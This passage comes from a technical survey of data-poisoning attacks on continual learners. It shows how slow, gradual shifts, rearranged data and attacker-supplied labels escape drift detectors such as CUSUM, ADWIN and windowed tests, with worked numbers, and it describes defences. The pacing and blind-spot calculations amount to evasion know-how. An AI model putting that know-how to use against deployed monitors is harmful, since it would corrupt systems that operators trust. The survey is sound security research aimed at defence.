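The ceiling depends on honest data staying centred on one point. Kloft and Laskov give the opposite as the reason for updating the detector, since network traffic varies strongly with the time of day. Suppose that the honest centre itself moves h radii towards the attacker's target, slowly enough for the detector to keep accepting honest points. The two pulls then balance at

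D = h + ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker with a 5% share could not reach the WebDAV exploit alone. But if honest drift moved the centre 0.126 radii toward the exploit, the attacker could supply the remaining 0.053. Drift in the opposite direction would make the attack harder. An attacker who can wait can choose a time when the honest data are drifting toward the exploit.

The analysis also assumes that the attacker's share of the points is constant. Suppose a detector with n = 1,000 receives 10,000 points a day, 500 of them from the attacker. If the attacker spreads them evenly, the share is always 5% and the ceiling is 0.053 radii. If the attacker sends all 500 during a quiet stretch in which only 500 honest points arrive, the share rises to 50% and the expected displacement by the end of the stretch is 0.39 radii, which would be enough for every exploit in the experiments. A limit on the attacker's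 daily share is therefore a poor safeguard for a detector whose memory covers only an hour or two. Operators also rarely know the share, because the attack points look normal to the detector.

The learner is also unusually simple, with a radius that never changes. Kloft and Laskov warn that a detector that also learned its radius would be open to attacks on the radius. An attacker could then widen the accepted region as well as move it. Rubinstein and colleagues' attack on a network traffic detector works similarly, by teaching the detector to accept larger swings.

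The formulas also apply to versions of the detector that use a kernel to measure similarity, which lets them draw much more complicated boundaries around the normal data. In these versions, the ideal attack point may not correspond to any real input, so the formulas can overstate what an attacker could do. For a security guarantee, overstating the attacker's power is safer than understating it.

### Learners with more complicated updates

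Most learners have no formula as simple as i/n. In the centroid detector, every point on the edge moves the average by the same amount, but in a classifier, an example's effect depends on the current parameters, which depend on all the earlier examples.

Wang and Chaudhuri therefore treated online poisoning as an optimisation problem. Their learner is a linear classifier, which makes its predictions from a weighted sum of the input's features. After each example it updates its weights by the rule

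w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t g_t,

where g_t is the direction in which the error on the current example, plus a penalty on large weights, grows fastest. The learning rate η_t sets the size of the step. The attacker, who can change at most K examples, looks for the altered stream that does the most harm. To estimate the effect of changing one example, the attacker traces its influence through every later update, and then adjusts the example in the direction that does the most harm.

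This search finds strong attacks, but not necessarily the strongest one. Its results show that a certain amount of damage is possible, whereas Kloft and Laskov's bounds limit the damage that any attacker could expect to do to their detector.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested their attacks on four datasets, using streams of 400 examples. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and only the final model mattered, the most effective changes were near the end of the stream. When the rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, the most effective changes were near the beginning, and the attacks did more damage.

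This result is compatible with the analysis of the centroid detector because the two attackers could alter different data. A learning rate that falls as 1/t resembles the unlimited memory that made the centroid detector harder to move, but Kloft and Laskov assume that the first n points are honest. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker could alter the earliest examples in the stream, when each update was still large, and Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that the later models depended heavily on those few examples.

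A long memory also keeps poisoned data after an attack ends. Suppose an attacker moves a centroid detector by half a radius, starting from n = 1,000, and then stops. If the detector accepts all the honest points that follow, the displacement falls to a tenth of its value after about 2,300 of them with a fixed memory and about 14,800 with an unlimited one. A long memory therefore helps mainly when the operator can be confident that the early data are clean. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the models from the second half of the stream, but they did not test this defence.

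More recent work covers other learners. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, bound the long-run harm that an adaptive attacker can do to a running average or a linear classifier. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that a broad family of continual learners is not guaranteed in general to converge to the best model if an attacker keeps shifting the data in a constant fraction of tasks. The centroid detector behaves similarly, since a constant share of poisoned data keeps its average away from the honest centre however much data arrives.

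*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives a bound that depends on the learner's flexibility, measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points to which its possible models can assign labels in every combination. If an attacker can corrupt a fraction η of the training examples, with η below 1/d, then for any learning method there is some data distribution on which the attacker can add an error of order √(dη). Because of the square root, reducing the attacker's share a hundredfold lowers this bound only tenfold, whereas it would lower the centroid detector's ceiling about a hundredfold when the share is small. The result covers a single round of training on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't estimate how much an attacker could gain by spreading the changes over time.

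## Why slow change escapes drift detectors

A drift detector that compares new data with old can miss a gradual-shift attack for two reasons. First, the windows of data it compares may differ by less than the random variation between samples. A slow, steady shift in one direction escapes detection this way, and more data would reveal it. Second, the data may change without affecting anything the detector measures in those windows, in which case more data would not help.

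### Too little evidence in each comparison

Suppose a detector monitors one quantity whose mean rises by r with every observation, while individual readings scatter around the mean with standard deviation σ. The detector compares the averages of two adjacent windows of l observations each. Every reading in the recent window arrived l observations after its counterpart in the older one, so the averages differ by r·l. The random error in that difference, its standard error, is σ√(2/l). The ratio of the two determines how visible the drift is:

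r·l / (σ√(2/l)) = r·l^(3/2) / (σ√2).

Suppose σ = 1, l = 100, and the detector raises an alarm when the averages differ by four standard errors, which is 0.57. If r = 0.001, the expected gap is 0.1, or 0.7 standard errors. Random variation must add the other 3.3 to trigger an alarm, which happens in about one comparison in 2,000. A detector that makes one comparison every 100 observations therefore has about a 2% chance of raising an alarm in the first 5,000 observations. By then the mean has moved five standard deviations. A sudden shift of that size would have produced a gap almost nine times the alarm level. Testing after every observation makes an alarm more likely, but the probability stays well below one half.

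Longer windows help a great deal because visibility grows with l^(3/2). With windows of about 320 observations, the expected gap in this example would reach four standard errors. But the attacker can slow down in response. If the operator makes the windows four times as long, the attacker can stay equally well hidden by moving at one-eighth the speed. Khan and Sadaoui also note that long windows can miss rapid changes.

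Averaging over a long window also understates the change within it. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives an example in which the mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting this stretch in the middle produces two averages about 5 apart, half the difference between its ends. Moving the split brings one average closer to the value at its end of the stretch and takes the other further from the value at its end. If the rise is steady, the gap between the two averages stays the same wherever the split falls.

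Benchmarks rarely include drift as slow as a patient attacker could make it. In Khan and Sadaoui's "gradual" test streams, which are synthetic and involve no attacker, each transition takes 1,000 of the 40,000 samples, and the detectors use windows of 50. During a transition, the share of new data changes by about 5 percentage points on average from one window to the next. If the same transition took 100,000 samples, the change would be 0.05 points.

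Researchers also often judge a detector by the accuracy of the model that relies on it. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that this accuracy is weak evidence that the detector works. A detector that raises many alarms makes the model retrain often, and frequent retraining can improve accuracy whether or not the alarms correspond to real drift.

### Fixed, growing and adaptive references

The attacker in the example benefits from a reference window that moves with the data. Suppose the detector instead compares every later window with a fixed set of 100 observations from before the drift. After t observations, the expected gap is about r(t − 50). It passes 0.57 after about 620 observations, so an alarm is likely within about 700, when the mean has moved 0.7 standard deviations rather than five.

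A growing reference gives a similar result. It absorbs some of the drift, so the gap eventually widens only half as fast, but the reference average also becomes more precise as data accumulate. If the reference starts with the same 100 clean observations, the expected gap reaches four standard errors after about 760 observations.

Natural drift at the same speed as an attack would set off the same alarm at the same time in a detector with a fixed reference. Operators use continual learners because they expect the data to move, so a detector that measures how far the data have moved since last year may only confirm what they already know. An operator might respond to each alarm by adopting the current data as the new reference, which would make the attacker's progress so far part of the baseline. With these resets, moving the mean five standard deviations would set off about eight alarms,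 each of which could be mistaken for natural drift.

Another approach lets the detector set the length of its own windows. In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed ADWIN so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. Its window grows while the data look stable. Bifet and Gavaldà also prove limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

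This design can detect even very slow drift. Suppose a model's error rate rises by one percentage point per 1,000 predictions, and ADWIN's window begins when the rise does. With the threshold formula that Khan and Sadaoui give and a confidence parameter of 0.002, ADWIN would react after roughly 10,000 predictions, when the error rate is about 10 points higher. If the rise is ten times slower, ADWIN would react after roughly 50,000 predictions, when the error rate is only about 5 points higher. Slowing down gives the attacker more time but reduces the total change they can make before an alarm. However, this depends on the error rate rising, which may not happen if the model adapts to the attacker's data.

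### How fast any detector could react

Statisticians studied the shortest possible detection delay long before continual learning became common. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first worst-case theory, in 1971. The theory assumes that observations follow a known distribution P0 until an unknown moment and a different distribution P1 afterwards. The detector may raise at most one false alarm every γ observations on average.

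The central quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P1‖P0) = E_P1[ln(p1(X)/p0(X))],

where p1 and p0 are the two probability densities. It measures how much evidence an average observation after the change provides that the change has happened. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least about

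ln γ / D(P1‖P0),

and that a CUSUM rule which adds up the evidence comes close to this limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula simply. The detector has to collect ln γ nats before it raises an alarm, and each observation supplies D of them on average.

That paper applies the formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up. It estimates that each token, a word or part of a word, supplies about 3.5 nats of evidence, so with γ = 100 the limit on the delay is 1.3 tokens. Small shifts supply far less evidence. If the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the mean shifts by μ, the divergence is μ²/(2σ²), which is 0.005 nats for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Halving the shift quadruples the delay in Lorden's formula.

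An attacker who knows γ, the average time to a false alarm, can choose the size of the shift based on it. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) show in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that Lorden's formula no longer holds in this case. They call an attacker covert if the average detection delay grows in proportion to γ, so that real alarms take about as long to arrive as false ones. For a shift in the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the attacker is covert if the shift is of order σ/√γ or smaller.

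Their formula gives the following approximate values for γ = 10,000 and σ = 1:

| Constant shift in the mean | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay in observations | 114 | 605 | 2,560 | 5,640 | 9,360 |
| Shift multiplied by delay | 34 | 61 | 77 | 56 | 9 |

These delays are for a CUSUM detector that knows the exact size of the shift in advance, so a real detector would usually be slower. The last row is the total shift the attacker adds before the alarm, which Ramtin and colleagues use to measure damage. This total is largest for a shift of intermediate size, and its maximum grows in proportion to √γ. An operator who tolerates fewer false alarms therefore allows more total damage.

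This measure suits an attacker whose harm adds up with every altered observation, such as someone who constantly sends a little extra traffic through a network. It is less informative about how far a continual learner moves. If the data shift by a constant 0.03 standard deviations, a learner that follows their average also ends up shifted by 0.03, however long the attack lasts. To move the learner further, the attacker has to keep increasing the shift.

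A result by Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, covers shifts that keep growing. They add up the divergence from one observation to the next and show that the shortest possible delay is roughly the time at which the sum reaches ln γ. If the mean rises by r per observation, the i-th observation supplies (ri)²/(2σ²) nats, and the first n supply about r²n³/(6σ²). Setting this equal to ln γ gives a delay of

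n ≈ (6σ² ln γ / r²)^(1/3).

For r = 0.001, σ = 1 and γ = 10,000, the delay is about 380 observations, and the mean has moved 0.38 standard deviations by the time of the alarm. If the attacker shifts the mean ten times more slowly, the delay rises to about 1,770 observations, but the mean has moved only 0.18 standard deviations by then.

Slowing down therefore does not help an attacker move the data further when the detector compares them with a known, fixed baseline. The calculation assumes that the detector also knows r, but Liang and colleagues describe a version that estimates unknown features of the change and, under certain conditions, achieves the same delay in the limit of rare false alarms. Their work does not involve an attacker, and one of their applications is detecting new waves of a pandemic. For most continual learners, however, the assumption of a fixed baseline fails.

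### Baselines that follow the data

A detector that keeps re-estimating what is normal can miss a slow rise completely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a form of CUSUM that adds up how far each reading exceeds a target mean, after subtracting an allowance that is often set at σ/2. If the target is fixed and the mean drifts upward from it by 0.001 standard deviations per observation, the gap between them passes this allowance after 500 observations, and the sum then tends to climb. If the detector keeps re-estimating the target from recent readings, the target rises too, and the gap can stay below the allowance.

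Suppose that the target is instead a moving average b, which the detector updates after each reading x by the rule

b′ = (1 − α)b + αx.

Like the centroid detector's average, the running mean follows a steady drift of r per observation at a constant distance of about r/α. For α = 0.01 and r = 0.001 standard deviations, this lag is 0.1 standard deviations. The allowance is 0.5, so the sum falls by 0.4 per observation on average and keeps returning to zero, however far the data have moved. Any drift slower than 0.005 standard deviations per observation produces a lag smaller than the allowance.

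Removing the allowance would make the detector sensitive to the lag, but it would also bring back the problem with honest drift. Each update moves the average by α times the reading's deviation from it, so the deviations add up to the total distance the average has moved, divided by α. A detector that sums them without an allowance is again measuring how far the data have moved since the start.

Engineers have faced the same problem without an attacker. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a system that estimates the slow drift in a stream of errors and subtracts it before looking for faults. A developing fault can look like slow drift, so the system might subtract it too. The paper proposes a moving average that leaves out the most recent errors, so that a fault does not immediately become part of the baseline it subtracts.

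Leaving out the latest 400 observations would increase the lag in the CUSUM example from 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, which equals the allowance. If the drift were half as fast, the detector would need to leave out the latest 900. Because the attacker can always choose a slower drift, the operator would have to keep lengthening the delay, and the detector would eventually be unable to follow legitimate change.

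### Drift that a window scheme cannot detect

More data would expose a steady drift in these examples, but some changes stay hidden even with unlimited data. Hinder and colleagues worked out which ones in their paper on adversarial attacks against drift detectors. They assume data arrives so densely that each window reveals its distribution exactly. Without random errors, the detector raises an alarm if and only if two windows it compares have different distributions.

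Suppose that the data at time t are a mixture of two distributions,

D_t = f(t)P + (1 − f(t))Q,

where f(t) is the share that comes from P. The detector compares whole windows, and a window's distribution depends only on the average of f within it. If f has the same average in both windows of every pair that the detector compares, the detector stays silent although the data are changing. The theorem states this for any changing distribution, by requiring the probability of every possible event to have equal averages in the two windows. It also works in reverse, because a detector with a valid distance measure raises an alarm in every other case.

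The undetectable patterns depend on how the system chooses its reference window. Hinder and colleagues derive them for three common schemes, assuming that the recent window has length l and that the detector makes a new comparison at every moment:

| Reference window | Patterns of f that never cause an alarm |
|---|---|
| Sliding, directly before the recent window and equally long | f repeats itself with period l |
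| Fixed, covering the time from 0 to a | After a, f repeats itself with period l and has the same average as in the reference |
| Growing, covering everything before the recent window, with comparisons starting at time a | f varies in any way until a, then stays constant at its average up to that point |

A detector that compares each day with the previous one misses a pattern that repeats every day, because each day-long window contains exactly one full cycle, wherever the window begins. A detector that compares only complete batches of data can also miss changes within a batch if the batches have the same overall mix.

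A steady one-way drift is not among these patterns. If f rises by r per unit of time, the averages of two adjacent windows always differ by r·l. With unlimited data, a detector with a sliding reference would detect this difference at once, however small r is, so in practice the drift escapes only because the samples are finite.

The proof for sliding windows allows one kind of temporary trend, in which different parts of the cycle move in opposite directions and the movements cancel out over each window. For example, the morning data could contain slightly more of P every day and the evening data slightly less, leaving the daily average unchanged. This trend must eventually stop, because f is a share and must stay between 0 and 1. But it could last a long time, and a model that treats mornings and evenings differently would learn the change.

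The theorem also implies a limit on what an attacker can hide from a detector whose fixed reference contains only honest data. With unlimited data, an attack escapes detection only if every later window has exactly the same overall distribution as the reference. The attacker therefore cannot add anything that honest data would not contain or change the proportions within a window, and can only change the order in which the data arrive. Reordering could still harm a learner whose memory is much shorter than the detector's window, since the learner would adapt to each temporary shift while the detector averages over it.

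### Testing the theorem

Hinder and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. The recent window held 100 samples, and the fixed and growing references initially held 100 or 150. The detector used maximum mean discrepancy and calculated each p-value from 2,500 random shuffles. They recorded each run's smallest p-value. A value near zero means the detector found the drift.

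The table gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile for three of the five streams, with a single 0.00 where both percentiles round to zero:

| Stream | Fixed, 100 | Fixed, 150 | Growing, 100 | Growing, 150 | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Random for 100 samples, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.00 |
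| Random for 100 samples, then periodic | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reported results matched the theory with one exception. The first row shows that detection depends on the exact window length. The detector misses the drift in the periodic stream when its fixed reference is 100 samples, which covers a whole number of cycles. A reference of 150 samples includes an incomplete cycle and has a different average, so the detector finds the drift.

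An attacker would therefore need to know the window length and time the data precisely. Hinder and colleagues warn that such drifts may be numerically unstable. Their experiment ran a detector on data built to evade it, but included no learner and no slow attack. It shows that the blind spots exist but does not show that anyone could use them to mislead a deployed model.

The same theory can help operators ignore changes they expect. In a second experiment, Hinder and colleagues used pressure readings from a water distribution network to look for a leak. Water use follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows, the detector reacted to weekends, while with one-week windows it mainly reacted to the leak. Windows of six and a half days did not have the same effect, which confirms that the weekly cycle was responsible. However, a one-week window also hides any other pattern that repeats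 every week, which an attacker could exploit.

### Changes that the distance measure ignores

A detector with suitable windows can also miss drift because it measures the wrong thing. Hinder and colleagues give the example of running the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature separately. Suppose a plant has a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor whose readings normally rise and fall together. If an attacker rearranges the pressure readings so that they no longer match the temperatures, each sensor still produces each value as often as before. Neither test detects the change, but a model that relies on the relation between the two readings now learns a false one.

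Detectors that compare a neural network's internal features have another weakness, because an attacker may be able to craft inputs that look different to a person but produce nearly the same features, or the reverse, as in ordinary evasion attacks.

The Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, trains a classifier to distinguish old samples from recent ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. Its sensitivity therefore depends on what the classifier can learn. Khan and Sadaoui note that D3 can identify only linear drift patterns. In the two-sensor example, a linear classifier could not separate the old data from the new, because the change affects only how the readings combine. Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried a version of D3 with a decision tree, which can in principle represent such combinations.

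The separate tests would miss the rearranged pressure readings even if the change happened overnight. But many systems run several checks, so an attacker might choose a change that one detector cannot measure and make it slowly enough that the others miss it too.

### Closing the blind spots

A drift detector can avoid blind spots in its distance measure by using one that is zero only when two distributions are identical, such as maximum mean discrepancy with a suitable kernel. An attacker then cannot construct two different distributions with a distance of zero between them, although detecting a small difference may still take many samples.

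Hinder and colleagues suggest combining detectors to cover the blind spots created by the choice of windows. A pattern escapes the combination only if it escapes every detector in it. With sliding windows of 100 and 150 samples, for instance, an undetectable pattern has to repeat every 100 samples and every 150, and therefore every 50. Adding a detector with a growing reference rules out even these patterns, because only patterns that eventually become constant escape it. A pattern that keeps repeating and eventually becomes constant must have been constant from the start, so in the limit of unlimited data, this combination detects every drift.

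The other remedy is a block-based detector, which looks for any change within a single window instead of comparing the averages of two windows. It can do this by testing whether a sample's content depends on when it arrived. Hinder and colleagues state that such detectors are not vulnerable to attacks on the choice of windows, since rearranging data within the window no longer hides the change.

Neither remedy supplies enough samples to detect a slow, steady drift. In the opening example, two adjacent windows of 100 observations differ by 0.7 standard errors. A block-based test could instead fit a straight line through all 200 observations, which is the most efficient way to find a steady trend in normally distributed data. The expected slope would still be only 0.8 standard errors from zero, far below the alarm level of four. To find the drift, the detector has to use data from a longer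 period, during which legitimate data may also have shifted.

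## How a model's own updates interfere with drift detection

An error-based drift detector monitors a model's mistakes, so it can miss a gradual shift if the model's updates correct those mistakes first. Collecting more data does not help in that case. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes error-based detectors as the largest group. It calls updating a model after an alarm "informed" adaptation and updating it whether or not anything has changed "blind" adaptation. Blind adaptation can erase the errors on which detection depends. Under informed adaptation, which many systems use, alarms also affect what the model learns next, and this gives an attacker a reason to trigger them.

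### Learning that erases the evidence

Minato and colleagues studied the first problem with an Adaptive Random Forest, a group of decision trees that vote on each prediction. Every tree keeps learning from new examples and has its own ADWIN detector. When a tree's detector issues a warning, the forest starts training a new tree in the background. If the detector then confirms the drift, the new tree replaces the old one. A CUSUM monitor outside the forest kept a running total of the forest's excess errors.

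In the main experiments, the correct label depended on whether the sum of two features exceeded a cutoff. Minato and colleagues moved the cutoff all at once, which made the existing forest wrong on an extra fraction Δe of its inputs. The forest then learned the new cutoff from the labels that followed, so the extra mistakes stopped after a burst.

To find out what ended the burst, they replayed the same data with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning within the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error, the first tree replacement removed 0.71%, and later replacements removed 0.56%. Even the small reductions from replacing trees made detection less likely. With a threshold of λ = 50 and a jump of 0.33, the monitor detected the change in 49 of 100 runs when the forest could not replace any trees, in 18 when it could replace only the first, and in none when it worked normally.

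The results depended strongly on the threshold:

| Threshold λ | Changes that the CUSUM monitor missed |
|---|---|
| 50 | Over 99%, whatever the size of the jump |
| 25 | All below a jump of 0.11, 8% near 0.33, and 96% at 0.50 |
| 8 | Few above a jump of 0.15 |

At λ = 25, the largest jumps were almost as hard to detect as the smallest. A larger jump adds evidence faster, but it also makes the forest adapt faster. On average, the running total peaked at about 5 for a jump of 0.028, about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, and only about 19 for a jump of 0.50.

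A threshold of 8 lies below most of these peaks, but it causes too many false alarms when the model makes some mistakes in normal operation. The forest's updates make this worse because a chance run of mistakes can lead the forest to replace a tree needlessly, and the new tree, trained on little data, makes more mistakes, which the monitor registers as drift. On one real data stream with a single known transition, a monitor using the related Page-Hinkley test raised 86 alarms on the adaptive forest and 7 on a single tree with no internal detector.

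### When a monitor misses the burst

Minato and colleagues also derive a condition under which a CUSUM monitor will probably miss a change. Let W be the number of predictions the model needs to recover, s_0 the running total when the change occurs, and δ the excess error that the monitor tolerates. During the burst, the total rises by μ = Δe − δ per prediction on average. The monitor misses the burst with probability at least 1 − ε if

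λ ≥ s_0 + μW + √((W/2) ln(W/ε)).

The monitor is likely to miss the burst if its threshold exceeds the sum of the starting total, the average evidence from the burst and a margin for chance. Suppose that the error rate jumps by 0.5, δ is 0.01, the total starts at zero and the model recovers after 50 predictions. The average evidence is then 24.5 and the margin for ε = 0.05 is 13.1, so a monitor with a threshold above 37.6 has at least a 95% chance of missing the burst. If the model never recovered, a monitor with a threshold of λ = 50 would raise an alarm after about 100 predictions.

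For this forest and a tolerance of 0.01, Minato and colleagues looked for thresholds that the running total would cross in 95% of runs while keeping false alarms within a set limit. A threshold of about 21.9 worked for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40. For jumps below 0.120, no threshold met both requirements. Other learners and data would have a different minimum detectable jump.

### Detectors that the mechanism spares

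This mechanism does not apply to detectors that compare windows of recent errors, because they do not have to build up a running total. Minato and colleagues tested several detectors on simulated financial data containing 1,080 drifts. With the adaptive forest, the Page-Hinkley test and EDDM detected none of the drifts, while ADWIN detected 1,063. KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to recent errors, detected all 1,080.

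ADWIN and KSWIN both have weaknesses. A widely used software library runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 predictions by default. With that setting, the external ADWIN missed more than half of the jumps above 0.35 when the forest's internal detectors checked at every step. KSWIN raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 predictions on streams where the model normally made some mistakes. A window test can also miss a burst that is short compared with its window.

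Another solution is to switch off the forest's internal detectors and tree replacement. With this static forest, the Page-Hinkley test detected 913 of the 1,080 drifts, because the errors persisted. However, the static forest is less accurate. After the largest jump in the cutoff experiment, its accuracy was about 74.5%, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest.

None of these experiments included an attacker. The cutoff experiments used only abrupt shifts, and although the financial data included transitions up to 1,000 steps long, Minato and colleagues list gradual drift as future work. They also assume that each true label arrives before the next prediction. If labels arrived 100 predictions late, the forest would make at least 100 predictions before it could start to learn, and the monitor would have more errors to count. The erasure should therefore be weaker in systems where labels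 arrive late.

### From sudden shifts to slow attacks

In these experiments, a missed alarm did little harm because the labels were correct and the forest regained its accuracy. A missed alarm is dangerous if an attacker has falsified the labels, because the model then appears to recover while learning from them.

Suppose an attacker controls the source of all the labels and wants the forest to misjudge half of its inputs. The attacker could move the cutoff in 18 steps, each causing an error jump of 0.028, and wait for the forest to adapt after each one. If the forest behaves as it did in the experiments, the running total will peak at about 5 on average during each step. The total would be unlikely to reach a threshold of 25 at any point, though it might cross a threshold of 8 by chance. Once the forest has adapted to the last step, it misjudges half of its inputs, but its recorded error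 rate is back to normal because the error is measured against the attacker's labels.

A continuous shift can be even harder to detect. Suppose the attacker's changes would raise a frozen model's error rate by ρ per prediction, and the learner takes about W predictions to absorb a change. The recorded error rate then stays about ρW above normal. If the attacker spreads a total rise of 0.5 over 50,000 predictions and W is 500, the excess is 0.005, half the tolerance δ = 0.01. The running total therefore tends to fall throughout the attack, and the learner's updates hide the shift as a moving baseline would.

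ADWIN's advantage also disappears here. For a model with a normal error rate of 10%, ADWIN would need more predictions than the model makes during the whole attack to establish a rise of 0.005. Minato and colleagues recommend making the external monitor react faster than the learner, through a lower threshold or more frequent checks. This helps the monitor catch the burst of errors that a sudden change causes, but a slow enough attack produces no such burst.

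### When the attacker supplies the labels

Few attackers control every label. If the attacker's share of the labelled data is ν, the error rate that the detector sees is

(1 − ν)e_H + νe_Q,

where e_H is the error rate on honest examples and e_Q is the error rate on the attacker's examples, measured against the labels the attacker chose. As the model moves towards the attacker's labels, e_Q falls. If honest labels cover the same kinds of input, e_H rises, and an attacker with a small share cannot hide a large rise.

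A narrow blind spot is much easier to hide. Suppose that advertisements for a certain watch make up 2% of the messages on which a spam filter receives feedback, and that the filter adopts whichever label is more common for them. The attacker's accounts mark a slowly growing fraction of these messages "not spam", while honest users mark the rest as spam. The recorded error rate rises by at most one percentage point, when the two sides supply equal numbers of labels. With a tolerance of 0.01, the monitor's running total therefore never tends to rise. When the attacker supplies 60% of the labels for these messages, the filter lets all of them through. The real error rate is then two points higher than before the attack, but the recorded rate is only 0.8 points higher, and the attacker supplies only 1.2% of all the feedback.

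*Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) analyses an attacker who keeps changing labels to steer an online learner towards a chosen target. It notes that changing labels takes less computation than altering inputs with many features, which makes it more practical when data arrive in a stream. The paper does not analyse how to avoid a drift detector.

The error record is more reliable when someone trustworthy assigns the labels, as the analysts do in the malware study by Yang and colleagues. It is least reliable when the system uses the model's own confident predictions as labels, because the model's output will nearly always match them.

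### Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose

In the second interaction, the detector works as designed, but its alarm leads to the damage. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a common arrangement with two signals. A warning makes the system start saving recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. If the detector then confirms the drift, the new classifier replaces the old one.

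Training a new classifier on the examples saved between the warning and the alarm can give an attacker influence far beyond their share of the data. Suppose someone inserts 250 false examples into a stream of a million. They make up 0.025% of the stream, but if the system saves 500 examples and all 250 are among them, they make up half of the new classifier's training data. The attacker has to keep up the deception for a while, however, because, as Khan and Sadaoui note, detectors of this kind require a new pattern to remain stable for some time before they treat it as drift and not noise.

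Retraining can follow a drift alert so quickly that people have little time to inspect the data for false labels. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* tested a system on web addresses disguised in new ways. The system's monitor flagged the shift within 18 seconds. In another 27 seconds, the system retrained on recent data, including the disguised addresses, and put the new model into service.

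*Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (Ino, Yoshida and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the danger with physical equipment. The target system monitored a cooling fan's vibrations. During training, it started a new model whenever it detected drift, on the assumption that the fan had another normal way of running. The researchers used sound to make the vibration sensor report a fault that did not exist. The drift detector raised an alarm, and the system trained a second model on the false readings. When the researchers later ran a fan with a real fault of the same kind, the system classified it as normal. The attack was not slow, and it relied on triggering the drift detector.

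A gradual-shift attacker has to avoid alarms, but could still benefit from faked drifts. If repeated false alarms lead the operator to raise the detection threshold, a slow attack can then shift the input more without triggering an alarm.

### Scattered examples and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk divide poisoning attacks on data streams into two types. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts separate corrupted examples, for instance with flipped labels. These examples do not form a pattern, so they are unlikely to cause a false alarm, but they can slow or distort the model's response to real drift. This method also suits an attacker who is still learning what the honest data look like.

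In concept-based poisoning, the false examples form a coherent group that looks like a real new pattern in the data, so filters for noise and outliers tend to miss them. The group can set off a false alarm or, during a real drift, pull the model in the opposite direction. The attacker needs to know a lot about the genuine data to construct it. Both types of poisoning can also waste human experts' time, because a system that requests labels for unfamiliar examples will send them the attacker's.

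To resist both types, Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector called RRBM-DD around a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress examples and reconstruct them. For each new example with features x_i and label indicators y_k, the detector computes the reconstruction error

R = √(Σ(x_i − x̃_i)² + Σ(y_k − ỹ_k)²),

where x̃_i and ỹ_k are the reconstructed values. It averages R over a small batch and tracks the trend across recent batches. If the trend up to one batch no longer helps to forecast the next, it signals drift.

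The network keeps training on new batches, so poisoned data could corrupt the detector too. Two additions are meant to prevent this. A robust gradient limits how strongly extreme examples can change the network, and a robust energy function includes a model of noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

The experiments compared RRBM-DD with five existing detectors on 12 data streams, each with at least a million examples. The instance-based attacks flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples, and the concept-based attacks inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. The table gives scores averaged over the 12 streams for RRBM-DD and the best and worst of the existing detectors. In the last column, only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels.

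| Detector | Flipped labels | False concepts | False concepts, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM (worst existing) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| WSTD (best existing) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| RRBM-DD | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

RRBM-DD scored highest on every stream. The false concepts lowered the scores more than the flipped labels did, although even 100 of them made up no more than about 2.4% of a stream. When Korycki and Krawczyk removed the two protective additions, the average score fell from 0.76 to 0.58 for flipped labels and from 0.70 to 0.35 for false concepts. The robust gradient helped more against flipped labels, and the robust energy function more against false concepts.

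The scores are useful mainly for ranking the detectors. Korycki and Krawczyk define the measure as the fraction of performance lost to poisoning, which would make a low score better, but they treat high scores as better throughout. Treating high scores as better fits their description of the accuracy results, in which classifiers paired with the existing detectors fell to or below the level of random guessing.

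The experiments also don't show how much of the damage came from false alarms. The scores depend on the accuracy of the classifier, an adaptive tree that learned directly from the poisoned examples and had its own drift detection. Both interactions could have occurred at once.

None of the attacks was slow, and a slow one would undermine the assumption behind the design. Korycki and Krawczyk expect genuine drift to become more common in the data over time, while attacks come and go and involve few examples. A gradual-shift attack persists and grows, as genuine drift does. Its examples are not extreme, so the robust gradient is unlikely to limit them much, and RRBM-DD's model of normal data could shift with the attack.

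### What a monitor has to observe

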